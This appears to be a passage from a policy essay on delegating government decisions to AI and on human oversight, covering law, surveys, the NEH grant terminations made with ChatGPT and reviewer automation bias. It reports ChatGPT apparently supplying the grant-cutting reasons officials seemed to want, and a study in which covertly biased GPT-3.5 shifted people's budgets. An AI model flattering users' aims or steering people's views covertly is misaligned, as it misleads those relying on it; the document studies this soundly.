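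People have to answer for a machine's decisions, and they need enough control over those decisions for accountability to improve them. If a minister could neither understand nor change a budget written by a machine, sacking her might satisfy the public but would not improve the next budget. Making the manufacturer liable would give it a reason to avoid lawsuits, but not necessarily a reason to treat pensioners well.

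A health board could be accountable for a machine's ranking of plans without doing the ranking itself, if it had chosen the machine, tested its rankings and kept the power to overrule them. But the board would also have to defend plan B to the 100 mildly ill patients who lose their treatment under it, and "The machine is usually right" would be a poor defence. If the board instead argued that the sickest have a stronger claim, and believed it, the board would be making the value judgement itself.

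### Taking part

Some people value deciding things together whether or not it leads to better decisions. Tasioulas compares a cancer diagnosis with a criminal sentence. Accuracy may be all that matters in a diagnosis, but he thinks we would lose something if a machine did the sentencing, even if it were less biased than a judge, because a machine does not share in human solidarity or have a reciprocal relationship with the defendant. He makes a similar argument about democracy, which affirms that citizens are free and equal members of a community. A government that made everyone content by drugging the water supply would leave out most of what makes a life go well.

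In *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence*, the political theorist Henrik Skaug Sætra (2020) points out that few people take much part in politics now, and that some might prefer more wealth and leisure to taking part. He also thinks machines could widen participation. In the WeBuildAI project, people helped design the algorithm that distributed donated food, which made the service more efficient and its results seem fairer.

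Participation can also do more harm than it is worth. If a machine's health budget would save 500 more lives a year than the elected government's, it would be hard to tell the bereaved families that voting was worth it. But a government can take the machine's advice without giving it authority. The lives are then at risk only if the government rejects good advice, so the harm from leaving the decision to people depends on how often that happens.

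### Losing the skill and fixing the values

An agency that delegates its judgements to an automated system may find it hard to take them back. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, call this "dependency". As a government relies on a system, it loses its own expertise, so it can do little if the system performs badly or the public turns against the system. Early success makes dependency more likely because it encourages the government to delegate more.

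Officials who lost the skill of judging outcomes could no longer tell whether the machine was judging well, which makes this loss worse than clerks forgetting long division, which few people regret. Sætra wants backup arrangements in case his technocracy fails, and mentions that Covid-19 confused many systems trained on normal behaviour. A backup would need people who still practise judging outcomes. Officials could keep their skill by deciding, say, one case in ten before seeing the machine's verdict. It is uncertain how quickly they would lose it otherwise, since Wuttke and colleagues argue from the theory of delegation and from public attitudes, and did not observe officials over time.

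Another worry is that machines will lock in today's values. Ford (2020), in *AI for Governance Belongs in Mechanism, Not Policy*, objects that a system trained on past decisions treats the past as the right guide to the future. He argues that human committees make new mistakes but sometimes discover better principles by making them.

Diversity of judgement matters as well as skill. Suppose 100 councils share an unjust policy, and each has an independent 2% chance of detecting the injustice in a given year. The chance that at least one detects it is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%, and the others can then learn from that council. If all 100 defer to the same model, that model needs an 87% chance of detecting the injustice to do as well, compared with 2% for a single council.

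Ford's objection is weaker against language models than against the programs he had in mind, because their training text includes the arguments of reformers as well as the decisions reformers opposed. Human institutions can also be slow to change. The British Treasury kept its main discount rate at 3.5% for more than twenty years. Developers can retrain a model much faster, but first somebody has to notice that its values are wrong and persuade them to retrain it.

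### Goals for people, policy for machines

Sætra's defence of machine government leaves the fundamental values to people. His argument has three premises. The first is that policies should be judged by a society's fundamental moral values, and that finding these values is the first purpose of politics. The second is that governments should adopt the policies that do best by that standard. The third is that AI is better than people at finding such policies in certain areas, including complex social and economic issues. He did not think AI was good enough in 2020, and said readers could treat his paper as void until it was.

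In a thought experiment, Sætra imagines a "magical decision box" that turns goals and constraints into policies. It has outperformed human experts in rigorous tests, but nobody can work out how it reasons. He would use it, arguing that politicians already rely on specialists whose reasoning they can't follow, and that they can judge the box by its results. He suggests that a human council could supervise real systems, which, unlike the box, come from companies that usually want to make a profit. Politics would then be about fundamental values, and more people might find they could take part.

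The scheme depends on separating goals from policy, and Sætra concedes that technical questions are political too. One of his examples shows how difficult the separation is. He suggests that AI could set speed limits and traffic lights to improve the flow of traffic while minimising casualties. These goals conflict. If a lower limit would add 200,000 hours a year to drivers' journeys and prevent one death, the system can't set the limit until someone decides how many hours of driving a life is worth, which voters have not done by endorsing both goals.

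Voters could try to settle every such trade-off in advance, but the list would be enormous. People also often don't know what they think of a trade-off until they see its results, as the hospital's managers found with plan A. If voters can revise their goals after seeing the machine's policies, they are evaluating outcomes again. Sætra's council would have to do the same, because it can't judge the machine by its results without deciding whether those results are good.

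Democracies do delegate decisions that mix facts with values. The British government sets an inflation target of 2%, and a committee of the Bank of England chooses the interest rate. The committee's choices affect borrowers and savers differently, and bringing inflation down faster may put more people out of work. Most people accept or at least tolerate this arrangement. But the committee has one main target, its members serve fixed terms and appear before MPs, and the governor must write a public letter of explanation if inflation misses the target by more than one percentage point. Parliament can also change the law. A machine with a similarly narrow task and named people accountable for it would be much easier to justify than Sætra's general technocrat.

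The case for delegating judgement to machines is stronger when the people who now decide are bad at it. Nyrup and colleagues acknowledge that people give too much weight to immediate rewards and are easily swayed by how a question is framed. Judges may give different sentences for similar crimes. Tasioulas thinks some of this variation is acceptable because a case can have several reasonable answers, but that doesn't help the person who gets the longer sentence. Sætra adds that power can't corrupt a machine, because a machine has no nature to corrupt. These are good reasons to check human judgements, and machines can help. A program that shows a judge that her last twenty sentences were harsher than her colleagues' might improve her next one without having any power over it.

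### Policy for people, mechanism for machines

Ford would reserve policy for people, whereas Sætra would give it to machines. Ford borrows a distinction from computer science between mechanism, a set of tools, and policy, which determines how to use them. He would let AI measure a car's speed or pick out the houses in an aerial photograph, but not help decide whether the police stop the driver, or even recommend which neighbourhoods they watch more closely. He thinks AI influence on policy should be illegal, just as foreign influence is.

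He also argues that people must be able to understand and contest the rules they live under, and that training data contain more biases than anyone can find and correct. His last argument, which comes from the political scientist Robert Dahl, is that however wise a guardian is at first, its aims drift away from the interests of the people it governs, because their interests change and the guardian is not accountable to them. This drift could last longer under an automated guardian, which would not die as a human dictator does.

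This is a good argument against letting a machine make policy, because it doesn't depend on the machine being stupid or malicious. It is less persuasive against letting one give advice. Ford expects officials to accept whatever the machine recommends and blame it when things go wrong, but researchers can test that prediction. A complete ban would also stop the hospital's managers from asking a model which patients they had forgotten.

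Mechanism is not free of values either, as Ford partly acknowledges. The engineer who sets a speed camera's threshold, for example, has to weigh accusing innocent drivers against missing guilty ones. Nyrup and colleagues' guideline deals with this better, because it applies to any controversial value judgement, including one built into a camera.

### What the public accepts

Some surveys suggest that many people would willingly accept a machine's authority, though this doesn't settle who is entitled to judge. The World Economic Forum's *Would AI be better at governing than politicians?* (2019) reports that a quarter of Europeans would prefer AI to politicians for policy decisions. Two years later, 51% wanted AI to replace at least some members of parliament, which Tasioulas takes as a sign of disillusionment with democracy. Support was even higher among Chinese respondents, according to Interaksyon's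 *Could AI replace politicians?* (2026).

People express more caution in surveys that ask separately about advice and decisions. In *Democracy by algorithm?*, Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara (2025) surveyed 990 people in the UK and 2,117 in Japan in November 2024. Respondents rated their support from 1 (none) to 5 (complete).

| Use of AI | UK average | Japan average |
|---|---|---|
| Helping members of parliament make better decisions | 2.12 | 2.48 |
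| Taking decisions for politicians | 1.40 | 2.21 |

Nearly four in five British respondents gave the lowest possible score to AI that replaces MPs, and almost half gave it to AI that helps them. Graduates were more favourable than others to AI that helps MPs but less favourable to AI that replaces them. In a German experiment from 2020, according to *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), people likewise saw AI as more legitimate when it supported human decision-makers, and consistently saw fully autonomous decisions as illegitimate.

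Political views are also linked to support for AI in government, though not in the same way everywhere. Gur, Hameiri and Maaravi (2024), in *Political ideology shapes support for the use of AI in policy-making*, surveyed 703 Jewish Israelis in April 2023. On a scale from 1 to 6, support for using AI in government decisions averaged 3.14 among people in the centre and on the left, and 2.85 among people on the right. Both averages are below the midpoint, and the gap is less than a third of a standard deviation. In both groups, people who considered this use of AI legitimate supported it more. On the right, support was also higher among people who believed other Israelis approved. In the centre and on the left, it was higher among people who believed AI would be useful, and lower among those who felt able to influence politics themselves.

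The Israeli result may have more to do with the government of the day than with ideology. The survey took place during protests against a right-wing government's plan to weaken the courts. On a 0–100 scale of warmth towards that government, the centre and left averaged 12 and the right 49. People who dislike a government that much may welcome almost any limit on it. Pickering and colleagues found the opposite pattern in the UK, where right-leaning people were slightly more supportive of AI in politics, and no clear relationship in Japan. In both countries, people who trusted their government more were also more supportive of AI that helps politicians, which is not what the Israeli case might suggest.

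In a preregistered British experiment, Wuttke and colleagues had people read about human or AI services in tax, welfare or bail decisions. Descriptions of AI making a service more efficient raised trust in government but lowered people's sense of control. When the description emphasised that nobody could understand the system, reverse the delegation or challenge a decision, both trust and the sense of control fell sharply. People who support AI only because it is efficient may therefore stop supporting it after the first scandal.

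AI can also make human decisions easier to accept. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, 2026) describes a system that interviews people about their experiences of a policy issue and displays those experiences alongside predicted support for the policy. In an experiment with 181 people, all of whom had a decision go against them, exploring the display increased their trust and made the decision seem more legitimate. The display might do the same for an unjust decision, so a government that used such a tool would still need to give people who lose a way to challenge the result.

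## Forms of human oversight of public decisions

Human oversight is any arrangement by which people set, check, stop, correct or answer for what an automated system does. It includes a clerk clicking "approve", someone challenging a result and a parliament repealing a law. These arrangements act at different times and give people different powers, so they catch different faults.

### What each form can catch

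In an invented example, a city uses a model to suspend housing-benefit payments for suspected fraud. The model's objective is to maximise the money recovered per hour of investigators' time. It has learned to target people who made small mistakes on their forms and don't argue, because their money is the quickest to recover. Some suspensions are individual errors, such as confusing a claimant with someone of the same name. Other faults appear only across many cases, such as suspending one district's residents three times as often as equally honest people elsewhere. The objective is also a poor one, because it directs investigators towards confused pensioners instead of fraudsters.

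| Form of oversight | When it acts | What the overseers can do | Does it reach the objective? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting goals and limits | Before use | Choose the objective and forbid some actions | Yes |
| Approving each decision | Before a decision takes effect | Reject or change it | Rarely |
| Monitoring | During use | Stop the system | Rarely |
| Sampling | After decisions | Correct cases and report patterns | Rarely |
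| Appeal by the person affected | After a decision | Reverse it | Rarely |
| Audit | At intervals | Examine the whole system | If the auditors' instructions allow |
| Court review | After someone sues | Annul decisions and demand records | If the objective may be unlawful |
| Legislature or citizens' panel | At any time | Change the law, or advise on changing it | Yes |

Setting goals and limits beforehand can prevent only the faults that somebody foresees. To rule out suspensions for small errors, the council would have to foresee that the model could raise its score by imposing them.

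A clerk who approves each suspension can catch the mistaken identity if she has the file and enough time, though how often reviewers do so in practice has to be measured. She won't see the pattern in the district, because she sees one claim at a time. She also won't normally question the objective, because her job is to decide whether a claim meets the criteria for suspension, as the muddled pensioner's claim does.

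Monitoring is good at catching sudden failures. If suspensions jump from 40 a day to 4,000 after a software update, a supervisor can switch the system off within the hour. But the supervisor would not notice a bias that was there from the start, because it causes no sudden change.

Checking a sample of decisions after they are made takes less work than approving every one beforehand. If a share p of decisions is wrong, a random sample of n decisions contains at least one error with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. When 1% are wrong, this probability is about 40% for a sample of 50 and 95% for a sample of 300. However, the check happens after decisions take effect, so a claimant wrongly refused a benefit may miss a rent payment before anyone finds the error.

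An appeal lets a claimant add facts about her circumstances that may not be in the file. But appeals catch only errors that harm someone who knows about the decision and has the energy to contest it. People whose fraudulent claims are still being paid don't appeal, and this model selects people who don't contest decisions.

Auditors can find the district pattern because they compare thousands of decisions. But if the city asks them only whether the model predicts recoverable money, they will approve it. Obermeyer and colleagues found the fault in the American health software because they compared its scores with patients' illnesses as well as their costs.

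A court can annul a policy objective only if it is unlawful, and only after someone sues. A legislature can replace the objective for any reason, and a citizens' panel can explain to the legislature why it should. Neither the legislature nor the panel is likely to notice when an individual decision rests on mistaken identity.

Reviewers of individual cases can still influence the objective indirectly. For example, clerks who keep meeting confused pensioners may complain until the city changes its criteria. But they need a way to object to the criteria themselves, and a screen that offers only "approve" and "reject" doesn't provide one.

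### Loosening review in stages

An agency can also begin with strict review and relax it as evidence builds up. Suppose a health service lets an AI system prescribe acne treatments without a doctor's visit. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample. Throughout, the system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments.

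The early stages should reveal common errors but may miss rare ones. If the system makes a dangerous choice for one patient in 500, the chance of seeing at least one such case is 18% among the first 100 patients and 63% among the first 500. The short list therefore still matters after the doctors step back, because it limits the harm a rare error can do.

This approach suits tasks whose goal nearly everyone shares. If the city's clerks approved 500 suspensions in a row, the council would learn that the model applied the criteria as the clerks did, but not whether the criteria were good.

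### What the law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it enough. When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, two competent people must normally confirm the match before anyone acts on it.

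These duties don't apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III. That list includes systems that help decide public benefits, asylum claims and court cases. AKOS, a Slovenian regulator, says the high-risk rules as a whole are postponed to 2027 or 2028, depending on the type of system.

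Article 14 mainly concerns people who watch a system or act on its output. The Act deals with a system's objective in its list of technical documentation, which requires developers to record what a high-risk system is designed to optimise for. This record will help auditors and regulators, but the requirement doesn't oblige anyone to approve the objective.

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions for contracts, explicit consent, and laws that contain suitable safeguards. Under the contract and consent exceptions, a person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing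 a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. Having someone sign off on the machine's answer may therefore not be enough to avoid Article 22.

Britain loosened its version through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose provisions on this took effect in February 2026. The Act keeps tight restrictions mainly for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. Organisations may generally automate other significant decisions if they tell the people affected and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A decision counts as solely automated if it involves no "meaningful human involvement", and ministers can make regulations about what that means. Much of the protection now comes after the decision rather than before it, so it depends more on people being willing to complain.

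In Canada, the form of oversight depends on how serious a decision's effects could be. Under the 2019 Directive on Automated Decision-Making, federal departments complete a questionnaire that places each system at one of four levels, and publish the result. A system may decide alone if the effects would be minor or easy to reverse. At the top two levels, where the effects would be hard or impossible to reverse, a human must make the final decision. Departments must also explain decisions and offer a way to challenge them. The government revised the directive in June 2025 and gave departments a year to bring existing systems into compliance.

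In April 2025, the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21, which covers "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or other significant effects. Agencies had a year to start testing such systems before use, assessing their impact, monitoring them, training staff, and providing suitable human oversight. Where appropriate, people affected must have access to human review and a chance to appeal. An agency that can't meet these requirements must stop using the system unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver. Because the memorandum is an instruction to agencies, it gives citizens much less protection than a law they could enforce in court.

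The impact assessments in Canada and the United States come early enough to change an objective, but the agency that wants the system usually conducts them. The remaining duties mostly concern individual decisions, so the city could give every claimant a notice, a human reviewer and an appeal while still directing its investigators at pensioners.

Official guidance focuses more on how a system is designed. The UK's Committee on Standards in Public Life, which took evidence from Nyrup, Whittlestone and Cave, reported in 2020 that public bodies should assess at the design stage how a system might affect standards such as openness and accountability, decide who is responsible for it, and tell citizens how to appeal. The committee thought the government was failing on openness but saw no need for a new AI regulator.

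The CRAFT principles, set out by Fourie and colleagues in 2026, are control, rigour, accountability, fairness and transparency. Under these principles, policymakers should decide what a model is for and keep the ability to work without it. They should check its output against original sources, name a person who answers for each decision, and look for groups the model has under-represented. They should also disclose its use, more fully when it contributes to a policy's substance than when it corrects grammar. Fourie and colleagues disclose that a model wrote the first draft of their summary table.

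### The humanities grants

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a federal agency that pays for research, archives, films and exhibitions. Expert panels, staff and an advisory council normally review applications before the agency's chair decides. In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to end grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion, as far as the law allowed. In early April NEH grantees received notices ending more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million.

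Colleen McMahon, a federal judge in New York, described how this happened in her May 2026 opinion in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. NEH staff first rated the grants awarded since January 2021 by how closely they related to DEI and other subjects the president had targeted. Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, two young officials from DOGE, the president's cost-cutting unit, then took over. Neither had any experience of awarding grants or assessing scholarship.

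For each grant that staff had marked as not applicable, Fox gave ChatGPT the short description and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He requested a yes or no and an explanation, all in under 120 characters. He did not define DEI or know how ChatGPT understood it. He and Cavanaugh did not read the grant applications.

Asked whether grant projects related "at all" to diversity, ChatGPT answered yes for a whaling museum that wanted an "inclusive" exhibition, for old recordings of the Boston Pops orchestra, and for the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany. It answered yes for discussions of Chinese American veterans' experiences, but no for a project in which veterans and other West Texans would discuss books about war. The wording of the prompt explains much of this, since almost any project relates to diversity in some way. McMahon also suspected that ChatGPT had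 inferred the officials wanted reasons to end grants, and had supplied them.

Michael McDonald, the agency's acting chair, received the list, but nobody told him that ChatGPT had written the reasons. On 1 April he asked Fox to spare any grant whose stated reason showed no connection to DEI, but acknowledged that the decision was Fox's. Fox and Cavanaugh refused. DOGE staff drafted the notices and sent them with McDonald's name typed at the bottom. About 40 grants from the Biden years survived.

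McDonald noticed bad classifications, as someone reviewing individual cases can, and with the power to correct them he might have saved the whaling museum's grant. But he assumed in his request that a real connection to DEI was a reason to end a grant.

McMahon held that the government could not use that criterion at all. The NEH funds private scholarship, so ending grants because of the views they seemed to express violated the First Amendment. Selecting grants to end by race, religion or sex violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. DOGE also had no legal authority to end the grants. Congress had told the NEH to support work reflecting the country's diversity and to give particular regard to under-represented scholars. McMahon found that 1,057 grants had ended solely because of the DEI label. A more accurate model would not have applied that label to the Boston Pops grant,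 but the criterion would still have been unlawful.

The government's lawyers argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any discrimination. McMahon answered that DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt and adopted the answers, so the classifications were "the Government's own". The lawyers could not identify any grant that Fox had kept because he disagreed with ChatGPT's reason for labelling it DEI. By McMahon's reasoning, an agency that acts on a model's classifications is responsible for them even if nobody has checked them, so it has good reason to check them first.

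McMahon ordered the government to rescind the terminations. The government appealed on 6 July 2026, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, so a higher court may reach a different result.

### Drafting rules with Gemini

In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the Department of Transportation intended to draft regulations with Google's Gemini. According to meeting notes, its general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, said that the department didn't need perfect rules, or even very good ones. He said, "We want good enough," and added that they were "flooding the zone."

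Ascher (2026) recounts in *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans* that officials expected Gemini to do 80–90% of the work of writing a rule and to produce a draft within 20 minutes. One supporter of the plan dismissed the detailed justifications that accompany rules as "word salad". Staff feared their job would shrink to proofreading.

Writing federal rules faster could do a lot of good. A rule often takes years to write, and people may die in accidents that an earlier safety rule would have prevented. If officials have already decided what a rule should do and have the evidence for it, little is lost when a machine writes the first draft.

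A safety rule depends on judgements about how much cost or delay is acceptable to prevent a death, and a complete draft from Gemini will contain an answer whether or not an official has considered the question. Faster drafting also leaves reviewers less time for each rule. Suppose ten lawyers each work 1,500 hours a year and a proper review takes 300 hours, so that together they can review 50 rules a year. If Gemini drafts 500, each rule gets 30 hours. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) points out that the administration has also been slashing the federal workforce. These cuts make proper review harder.

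### The duty to give reasons

American agencies have to justify their rules under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. An agency normally publishes a proposal, invites public comments, and issues a final rule with an explanation that responds to the significant comments. Courts can set aside a rule that is "arbitrary" or "capricious". Under a 1983 Supreme Court decision, a rule is arbitrary or capricious if the agency relied on factors Congress did not intend it to consider, ignored an important part of the problem, or gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence.

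The stated reasons must also be the real ones. In 2019 the Supreme Court rejected the government's explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census because it was contrived. McMahon cited that decision to explain why she had refused to accept the government's first file on the humanities grants. Its 27 documents contained no account of how anyone had selected the grants. After she ordered a fuller search, the government produced about 3,700 more documents, which revealed the use of ChatGPT. One version of the notice to grantees had stated that their projects no longer fitted the agency's priorities and had failed to comply with the terms of the grant, but it did not mention DEI or ChatGPT.

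Ascher infers from this body of law that an agency must be able to defend any model that informs a rule, must respond to public comments itself, and must not settle the important questions in advance. He argues that officials can't meet these duties by approving or proofreading a model's draft, because they must confirm for themselves that its reasoning is sound. He calls the argument reasonable but untested. The humanities case did not test it because McMahon ruled on constitutional grounds and on DOGE's lack of authority.

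It is less clear whether the agency must also explain how the model works, which it often can't do. According to Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, agencies buy many of their models from contractors and probably don't fully know how the developers trained them. Lee (2026), in *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*, cites a computer scientist's view that generally nobody can understand how most current systems reach their conclusions.

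Whether officials can justify a decision made with a model's help depends largely on how they used the model. If Gemini drafts an argument that a new brake standard would prevent 40 deaths a year, officials can check the crash data, adopt the argument and defend it as their own. They don't need to explain how Gemini works, just as they wouldn't need to explain how a junior lawyer's brain produced a draft. But when the model's output is itself the ground for the decision, as when ChatGPT answered "yes" about a grant, officials who have read nothing else have no reasons of their own to give.

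Sorting public comments can cause the same problem. Lee reports that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses a model to classify comments as supporting or opposing a proposed rule, and that the Department of Transportation uses one to categorise comments. Suppose 15 of 20,000 comments on the brake standard warn that the new brakes overheat on mountain roads, and the model files them under general opposition. An official who reads a random 200 comments has a 14% chance of finding at least one of them. The agency could ignore a serious objection without knowing that anyone had raised it. Asking the model to list every distinct objection, however rare, would be safer than asking it to count supporters and opponents.

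People can challenge the use of a model only if they find out about it. Ascher therefore urges opponents of a rule to press the department, in court and in their comments, to disclose whether it used AI. In *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (2026), he adds that agencies should use language models only as far as accountable officials can meaningfully review the work. This would still allow many uses, such as reviewing literature and looking for weaknesses in a draft.

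### Would AI make agencies easier to scrutinise?

Agencies were hard to understand long before they used language models. In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo (2026) describes a "capability-accountability trap" that he dates to 1887. Technological change forces government to become more sophisticated, which makes agencies harder for courts and Congress to understand. The law has responded by adding procedures, which in Caputo's view have slowed agencies without ensuring democratic control.

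In a later essay, Caputo argued that AI could help government escape this. He described bureaucracy as society's way of perceiving, reasoning, deciding and remembering on a large scale, and thought AI could improve all four and make agencies easier to scrutinise.

The economist James Broughel replied in *A Busier Government, Not a Better One* (2026) that better information won't help much if officials' incentives stay the same. Caputo's argument assumes that the reasoning an agency publishes is the reasoning it used. Broughel thinks officials mostly make decisions elsewhere and justify them afterwards, in which case AI might only produce better-looking justifications.

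Broughel also expects AI to damage public comment, one of the ways agencies learn. When the Government Accountability Office surveyed 52 federal offices, almost all reported that public comments had led to substantive changes in their rules. A detailed comment used to take expertise and money to write, which suggested that its sender had a stake in the rule and something useful to say about it. Suppose an agency used to receive 50 detailed comments on a rule, 40 of them from people who knew the subject. If anyone can now generate such a comment in seconds and the agency receives 4,000, the same 40 make up 1% of the total. Officials may start to discount all of them, and the experts may stop writing. Even before language models made this easy, nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on a 2017 proposal about internet regulation were fabricated, according to New York's attorney general.

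Caputo accepted that agencies need incentives to use AI well and that legal reforms are probably necessary. But he answered that Congress, the courts and the public could also use AI to oversee agencies directly. For example, a congressional committee with a good model could compare every claim in a 900-page rule with the studies it cites. The same model could probably pick the 40 informed comments out of the 4,000 by checking their content instead of their polish.

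The humanities case gives each of them some support. As Broughel would expect, the notices concealed how the officials had chosen the grants. But because Fox used ChatGPT, there was a written question and reason for each grant he checked. Talking the list over with Cavanaugh would not have left that record. Ascher says such direct evidence of discrimination is extremely rare in constitutional cases.

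That evidence came out only because a judge had the power to demand it. A model working for Congress could have read 3,700 documents in an afternoon, but the government was handing over only 27. The power to obtain records seems to matter more than the capacity to read them. Officials who have learned from the case may also word their prompts more carefully or delete them, so requiring officials to keep prompts and outputs would improve scrutiny more than a better model would.

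Overseers who rely on AI would also have to judge whether it was serving them well. Caputo warned in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (2025) that people who use AI to govern AI may be unable to understand its decisions or tell whether they match the users' interests. Congress could reduce this risk by using a different model from the agency's, since two copies of the same model would tend to miss the same problems.

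## Whether human reviewers correct automated advice

Laws on automated decisions often rely on a person to check the machine's advice. Whether the reviewer catches mistakes depends on what information they can see, how much time they have, what they can change, and what they will be held accountable for.

In 2013, Dutch authorities introduced a self-learning system to look for fraud in applications for childcare benefit. The authorities approved low-risk applications automatically and immediately suspended payments to high-risk applicants. Officials then reviewed the riskiest files. According to *The Impoverished Publicness of Algorithmic Decision Making*, nobody told these officials why the system had given a file a high score. They could look for fraud in the file, but they could not tell whether the system had flagged it for a bad reason. They also could not catch fraud in the applications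 that were approved automatically.

### Forty-two seconds a case

Suppose a benefits agency has a system that makes 3,000 recommendations a day and five reviewers who each spend seven hours a day checking them. Even without breaks, the reviewers have only 42 seconds per case, which is long enough to spot a wrong date of birth but not to read a medical report or telephone anyone.

Suppose also that 5% of the recommendations are wrong and that the reviewers' override rate, the share of recommendations they change, is 1%. Each day 150 recommendations are wrong and the reviewers change 30. Even if every change corrects a mistake, they catch only a fifth of the mistakes and let 120 through. If they picked the 30 at random, they would correct one or two mistakes and spoil 28 or 29 sound recommendations.

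In Poland, clerks had to review a system's recommendations for allocating help to the unemployed. Gur and colleagues, citing earlier work, report that the clerks questioned fewer than 1% of the recommendations. The clerks may well have been rubber-stamping, but the figure alone doesn't prove it. If only 0.5% of the recommendations were wrong, clerks who questioned 1% could have caught every mistake. To know how well they did, we would need the system's error rate, but an agency that relies on its reviewers to find errors may have no separate count of them.

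It also matters which recommendations reviewers change. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which people monitoring a system were less likely to step in when its recommendations were least accurate. Involving a person made automated decisions more popular but less accurate. If the agency's reviewers behaved like this, they would catch well under a fifth of the mistakes.

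### The case against relying on reviewers

An official shows automation bias when she pays a fraudulent claim because the system raised no alert, or suspends an honest claim although the papers in front of her contradict the system. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, cites evidence that experts make both kinds of error, and that training reduces the bias but does not eliminate it. In London, for example, police using live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were.

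Green examined 41 laws, proposals and other official documents on human oversight. He uses the term only for a person's judgement at the moment a system produces a particular result. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by machine, fourteen stressed human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human input. He argues that reviewers can't reliably provide this oversight, and that the policies therefore create a "false sense of security" about faulty systems.

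He adds that the policies shift blame onto junior staff. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed a sloppy investigation, and the force disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and the force's leaders had chosen to use it.

Some popular remedies can backfire. In several experiments, explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more. British and European guidance on data protection treats constant agreement with a system as a warning sign, but frequent disagreement is not necessarily better. Judges in several parts of the United States often overrode recommendations to release defendants, which led to more detention. Reviewers required to override a set number of recommendations could meet the quota by picking cases at random.

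Green's most basic objection is that agencies adopt a system because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to spot its bad predictions. This is hard to do. If a system is right 95% of the time, the odds that a recommendation is right are 19 to 1. Assuming both kinds of mistake are equally bad, a reviewer should override it only on evidence that is more than 19 times as likely to turn up when the recommendation is wrong as when it is right. Clerks who read the same data as the system will rarely have evidence that strong, though they might if they have just spoken to the claimant's doctor. The objection is much weaker when reviewers know something the system doesn't.

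### A mayor with a biased adviser

Unlike a risk score, a language model can argue for its recommendations and answer a reviewer's questions. Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, asked 299 Americans, about half Democrats and half Republicans, to imagine being a mayor and divide money among four services. Each participant submitted a budget, discussed it with GPT-3.5, then submitted a final version. Without telling participants, the researchers had instructed the model to be liberal for some, conservative for others and neutral for the rest.

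The table shows how participants changed their budgets, on average, when the model's politics opposed their own. The figures are percentage points of the total.

| Service | Democrats with the conservative model | Republicans with the liberal model |
|---|---|---|
| Education | −5.7 | +5.0 |
| Welfare | −2.7 | +3.4 |
| Public safety | +3.0 | −6.6 |
| Veterans | +5.5 | −1.8 |

Only the change in Republicans' spending on veterans was small enough to be consistent with no change. In a separate task on obscure policies, such as a stricter form of marriage contract, the biased models also shifted people's opinions, though not in every case.

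About 54% of the people who used a biased model recognised that it was biased. Fisher and colleagues did not detect any protective effect of recognising the bias, though their sample was too small to rule one out. The biased models used much the same persuasive techniques as the neutral one and differed mainly in what they emphasised, such as equality or the safety of citizens. A reviewer who checked such advice for false statements might find none.

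Changing one's mind after a discussion isn't a mistake in itself, but here the direction of the change depended on chance. Two participants with the same first budget would tend to end up with different ones if given different models. The participants were members of the public who would never have to defend their budgets, so a finance official might be harder to persuade. But GPT-3.5 was already dated in 2024, and a current model could argue much better.

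### Social workers with a risk score

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) describes a field experiment in a Colorado county where automated advice seems to have helped. Teams of about five social workers meet there each weekday to decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate, and they investigate about 30%. Between November 2020 and March 2022, the teams could see a risk score for some randomly chosen households but not for others. The experiment covered 4,681 children.

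The score ran from 1 to 20 and predicted whether a child would enter foster care within two years. It was based mostly on the family's past contact with child protection services and did not factor in the new allegation. The team heard the allegation, then looked up the score and discussed the case until everyone agreed. Teams did not have to use the score, but they consulted it in at least 73% of the cases where they could.

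Children whose scores were available had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. If the score had no effect, a difference at least this large would arise about 7% of the time. An index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment was also 0.05 standard deviations lower (p = 0.046). This evidence is encouraging but fragile, because the first result just misses the usual 5% threshold and the second barely meets it. The researchers had also chosen the six measures in advance without specifying how to combine them.

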